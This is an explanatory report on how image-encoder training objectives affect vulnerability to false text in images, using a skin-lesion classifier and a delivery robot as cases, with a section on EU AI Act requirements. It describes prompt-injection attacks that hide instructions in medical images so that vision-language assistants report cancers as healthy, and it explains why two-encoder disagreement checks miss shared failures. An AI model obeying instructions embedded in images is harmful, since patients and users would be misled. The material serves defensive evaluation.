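Few developers now have to choose between captions, crops and labels, because recent encoders combine them. SigLIP 2, which Google released in 2025, is trained to match images with captions, together with a decoder that learns to write captions and locate the things they describe. The last fifth of training adds self-distillation and the prediction of hidden patches. Meta's Perception Encoder, from the same year, starts with caption matching alone. Meta found that the best features for many other tasks were in the middle layers, so it trained the encoder further to make them available at the output. It produced one version for language models and another for spatial tasks such as tracking objects.

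Meta trained DINOv3's image encoder on images alone, then kept it fixed and trained a text encoder to match its output. This allows zero-shot classification without letting captions change the image encoder. False labels written in an image might still fool the model, because Meta also trained a few new layers on top of the image encoder, and these could learn to connect letter shapes with words if the encoder's output preserves the shapes. DINOv3 would be a good model for testing this, once with the text encoder and once with a linear probe.

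Other systems use two or more encoders. Cambrian-1, a family of assistants from New York University, combines several caption-matching encoders with DINOv2. OpenVLA, a model that controls robot arms, joins the outputs of SigLIP and DINOv2 for each patch and passes the result to a language model. Both teams combined encoders to improve performance, for instance by adding spatial detail that caption matching tends to lose. This fits Stevens and colleagues' finding that CLIP and DINOv2 have different features. Neither team tested whether combining encoders helps against false written labels.

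Caption matching remains common among the large developers that publish their designs. Google's Gemma 3 uses a SigLIP encoder, Meta's Llama 4 uses one based on MetaCLIP, and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL started from SigLIP 2. This is unsurprising because an assistant that answers questions about documents has to be able to read. A company that builds on such an assistant gets the encoder with it. A company that trains its own classifier on a downloaded encoder has more freedom, and so more responsibility to justify its choice, because trying a different encoder may take days instead of the months and budget needed to train one from scratch.

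### When two encoders examine the same picture

A pair of encoders could improve security if one could detect the other's errors. *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this fails when both parts of a system depend on the same photograph. The system it tests classifies skin lesions as cancerous or not. One part uses BiomedCLIP, a caption-matching encoder trained on medical images, to find the five most similar photographs in a library of 1,609, and takes their majority diagnosis. The other part is a vision-language assistant that receives the photograph and the retrieved examples. The researchers added faint text with a false diagnosis, such as "benign lesion, no malignancy", to 344 test photographs.

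If the two parts disagree, the system can alert a doctor. In a yes-or-no decision, however, two wrong answers are always the same answer, so this check misses every case in which both parts fail. Let $p_{\text{one}}$ be the share of cases in which exactly one part is wrong, and $p_{\text{both}}$ the share in which both are. The check catches this fraction of the cases with an error:

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{one}}}{p_{\text{one}}+p_{\text{both}}}$$

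When the system cropped the photograph to the lesion before searching the library, both parts were wrong in 55% of all cases, and the check caught 29% of the cases with an error. When it searched with the whole photograph, both parts were wrong in 35% of all cases, and the check caught 57% of the cases with an error. The models, photographs and false text were the same, and the main difference was the size of the letters after the software shrank the picture to the encoder's 224 pixels. In one example, the letters were 9.1 pixels high with cropping and 2.6 pixels high without it, which is too small for BiomedCLIP to read reliably.

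This experiment doesn't test a pair with different objectives. Both parts can read, and the assistant also receives the examples that BiomedCLIP retrieved, so BiomedCLIP's errors can spread to the assistant. A pair in which only one encoder reads might do much better. Suppose a false word misleads the reading encoder in 50% of cases, while the other encoder ignores the word but is wrong in 10% of cases for unrelated reasons. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in 5% of cases and exactly one is wrong in 50%, so the check catches 91% of the cases with an error. These figures are invented, and they assume that a self-supervised encoder ignores the word, which nobody has measured.

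The benefit also requires two separate answers. Cambrian-1 and OpenVLA merge the encoders' outputs before producing an answer, so there is no disagreement to detect. The language model learns how much to rely on each encoder from ordinary training pictures, in which written words are usually accurate. NIST similarly reports that when a model combines different kinds of input, such as images and text, having the same information in two forms does not by itself protect it from an attacker who changes one of them. Researchers have also found efficient ways to attack several inputs at once. An attacker with copies of both encoders could likewise look for a pixel change that misleads both.

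### A skin-lesion classifier

A company might want to sort photographs of skin lesions into "refer to a dermatologist" and "no referral needed". This task never requires reading text. Missing a melanoma is much worse than making an unnecessary referral, so the company should worry most about anything that makes a cancer look harmless.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) shows how badly this can go when the product is a general assistant. The researchers asked four assistants to describe 18 medical images with confirmed cancers, including three photographs of melanomas. They then added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. Depending on the trial, the instruction was in the prompt, in the image or in an earlier image.

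| Assistant | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Tiny or low-contrast text, which a doctor could easily overlook, worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. With low-contrast text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate fell from 58% to 33%. As a defence, the researchers showed each model's first answer to a second copy of the model and told it to search the image for malicious content. They also tried prompts that stressed ethical behaviour. Neither defence helped three of the four models, but the ethical prompts reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28%.

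These models date from 2024, and three melanomas are too few to support conclusions about skin cancer. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question in systems that advise surgeons. The attack works mostly by putting instructions into a language model's input. A classifier with two fixed outputs has no language model, so leaving the assistant out of this product removes that route of attack whatever the encoder's objective. This may improve safety more than the choice of encoder does.

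A plain classifier can still respond to a false diagnosis. Paul and colleagues measured whether added text moves an encoder's embedding in the direction of the text's meaning. Let $\delta$ be the change in the image's embedding, $t_p$ the embedding of the false diagnosis as typed text, and $C$ a set of unrelated phrases of similar length. After removing the general difference between image and text embeddings, they calculated

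$$\Delta_{\text{cap}}=\cos(\delta,t_p)-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\cos(\delta,t_c)$$

The result was 0.37 for BiomedCLIP and 0.33 for PubMedCLIP, both medical encoders, and 0.27 for an ordinary CLIP. Training on medical images and captions therefore gave no protection, and three encoders are too few to tell whether it increases the effect. Text of the same size without a diagnosis scored 0.04, too close to zero to count as an effect. Blurring and compression moved BiomedCLIP's embeddings almost as far as the false diagnosis did, but not towards the meaning of that diagnosis. This means the effect comes from the meaning of the words rather than from covering part of the picture.

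An attacker could add text to a photograph before or after it reaches the hospital. Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals often receive images from outside providers, on discs or through servers with varying protection, and they list blackmailers and malicious insiders among the possible attackers. Text can also appear by accident, as a clinic's label or a note beside the lesion. The other threats are pixel changes made by someone with access to the files, triggers in a downloaded encoder or in the training photographs, and tests that reveal whether a patient's picture was in the training data.

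The company has at least four candidates:

| Candidate | Reason to choose it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Medical CLIP | Can sort by a new diagnosis without new labels | A printed false diagnosis cost one such model 22 points on melanomas |
| Medical CLIP with its reading heads switched off | Recovers most of that loss | Recovered much less on sets with seven or eight diagnoses |
| Self-supervised encoder with a classifier trained on labelled lesions | No captions to teach it what words mean | No published trial with false labels |
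| Network trained only on labelled lesions | Learns from diagnoses alone | May use any writing that tends to accompany one diagnosis |

The figures for the first two come from *Dyslexify*. The main advantage of training on captions is that the model can sort images into categories nobody labelled, but that helps little here because the product has two fixed answers. If a self-supervised encoder or a label-trained network detects melanomas as well as the medical CLIP does, the company should start with one of those. If the medical CLIP is clearly better at finding cancers, the decision is harder, because ordinary misses put every patient at risk while attacks may be rare. A repaired CLIP could well cause less harm overall in that case.

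Whichever it chooses, the company should print false diagnoses on its own test photographs, along with harmless words and meaningless strings of the same length. It should count missed cancers instead of reporting overall accuracy, which can hide them. The letters should range from about 5 to 20 pixels high at the encoder's input, since the effect Paul and colleagues measured rose sharply between 6 and 10 pixels. A test with only smaller letters could make a vulnerable encoder look safe. The company should test cropping to the lesion separately, because cropping removes a label at the edge of the photograph but enlarges any text close to the lesion.

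If none of $n$ test photographs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so after 300 photographs without a failure, the rate could still be about 1%. The photographs also have to represent the patients. Of the 2,298 in the Brazilian collection that Paul and colleagues used, only 73 have a recorded skin type in the three darkest of six categories, and their second collection, from Argentina, has none. Even good results on representative photographs would leave the company exposed to pixel changes, hidden triggers and the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

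### A delivery robot

A delivery robot has to read house numbers, door signs and warnings such as "wet floor". An encoder that can't read would prevent an attack that may never happen, but it would cause failures every day.

But the robot does not need to read to recognise a kerb, a staircase or a child. Its designers can have one encoder recognise objects and obstacles, and a separate text-recognition program read signs and pass the words only to the software that checks addresses and warnings. Cao and colleagues suggested a similar division for their text-filtered CLIP. The household robot that Iranmanesh and Liu fooled with stickers had no such division.

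For object recognition, the designers could use a DINO-type encoder with a classifier trained on labelled street scenes, or a caption-matching encoder trained on images without text. A single encoder such as SigLIP 2 would be simpler and could recognise objects that nobody labelled in advance, but a false word could affect both reading and object recognition. The same could happen with a combined design like OpenVLA's. If the designers prefer a self-supervised encoder for both tasks, Fan and colleagues' results suggest that it would have to be very large to match CLIP on reading, which is a problem for a battery-powered machine.

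Distance makes the robot harder to test than the lesion classifier. Suppose a box 50 centimetres wide has letters 5 centimetres high on it, and the robot's camera produces frames 1,920 pixels wide. At a distance of $d$ metres, the letters are $50/d$ pixels high in the frame. If the software shrinks the whole frame to 224 pixels wide, the letters reach 6 pixels only when the robot is about a metre away. If the software first cuts out the box and scales it to 224 pixels, the letters are about 22 pixels high at any distance where the camera can resolve them, which might be up to about 8 metres. This second design is common, and Iranmanesh and Liu's robot used it. Designers who tested only whole frames from a few metres away would miss the problem.

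A useful set of trials would therefore cover the robot's whole approach to an object, in different light and from different angles. The designers should put true, false and meaningless words on obstacles and measure whether the robot still stops. They should also measure how often it reads genuine signs correctly, because a defence that blurs all writing would pass the obstacle test but leave the robot unable to work. If a language model plans the route, they should also test signs that give orders, such as "robots must leave parcels here". Since the robot records people in public, they should check whether its encoder can identify people by name from their faces, a risk that comes with training on captions.

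No choice of objective protects the robot from a well-made false sign. A robot that reads perfectly will follow a thief's notice saying "deliveries at the rear", and so might a human courier. The designers can reduce that risk by comparing signs with a map or the customer's instructions, and having the robot check with a person before it hands over a parcel somewhere unexpected. The choice of encoder could remove much of the danger that written words pose to the lesion classifier, but for the robot it mainly determines whether a false word can also interfere with recognising obstacles.

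### What the rules ask for

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level, and providers must declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned "pre-trained components", leaks of confidential information, and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The last category includes a false label on a sticker but not a clinic's label that misleads a classifier by accident, though another paragraph calls for resilience to errors and faults in the system's surroundings.

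Article 15 requires a level of performance but doesn't mention training objectives, so a company may use any encoder that performs well enough. But Annex IV of the Act, which lists the technical documentation for high-risk systems, requires providers to explain their main design choices, what they designed the system to optimise for, and how they used pre-trained systems from others. A company using CLIP for skin lesions would have to give its reasons in writing, which meets the second half of the definition of a safety decision, though the Act doesn't specify which reasons are good enough.

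None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the high-risk requirements. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Software that helps diagnose skin cancer would normally fall under the medical device rules in Annex I, so the 2028 date would apply. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, and it may then limit Article 15 and other requirements for those products.

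A system already on the market before its compliance date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This could discourage companies from replacing a vulnerable encoder, because they might lose the exemption if regulators treat a new encoder as a significant change.

The delivery robot falls under different rules. The same regulation removed machinery from most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The commentary in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes this as moving the protection, not dropping it. Much depends on which parts of the robot count as a "safety component", meaning a part intended to reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. An obstacle detector clearly qualifies,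 and a program that only reads house numbers probably doesn't. If both use the same encoder, its failure could endanger people regardless of each program's stated purpose.

Companies also lack an agreed way to show that they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems so far, on quality management. A system that meets such a standard is legally presumed to comply. Without one for robustness, nobody has settled whether a lesion classifier must be tested against false diagnoses, or how many failures would be too many. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in the Act's provisions and offer their analysis as a guide for future standards and benchmarks.

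NIST's taxonomy is non-binding guidance. For systems that classify or predict, it groups attacks into evasion, poisoning and privacy, according to the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge and the stage of the model's life cycle. This helps in listing threats like the ones above. The taxonomy also lists the defences against evasion that have held up best, such as training on attacked images, and notes that all of them reduce accuracy or require more computing power. But it "deliberately leaves aside" how organisations should decide what to build in light of such attacks, including which objective to choose.
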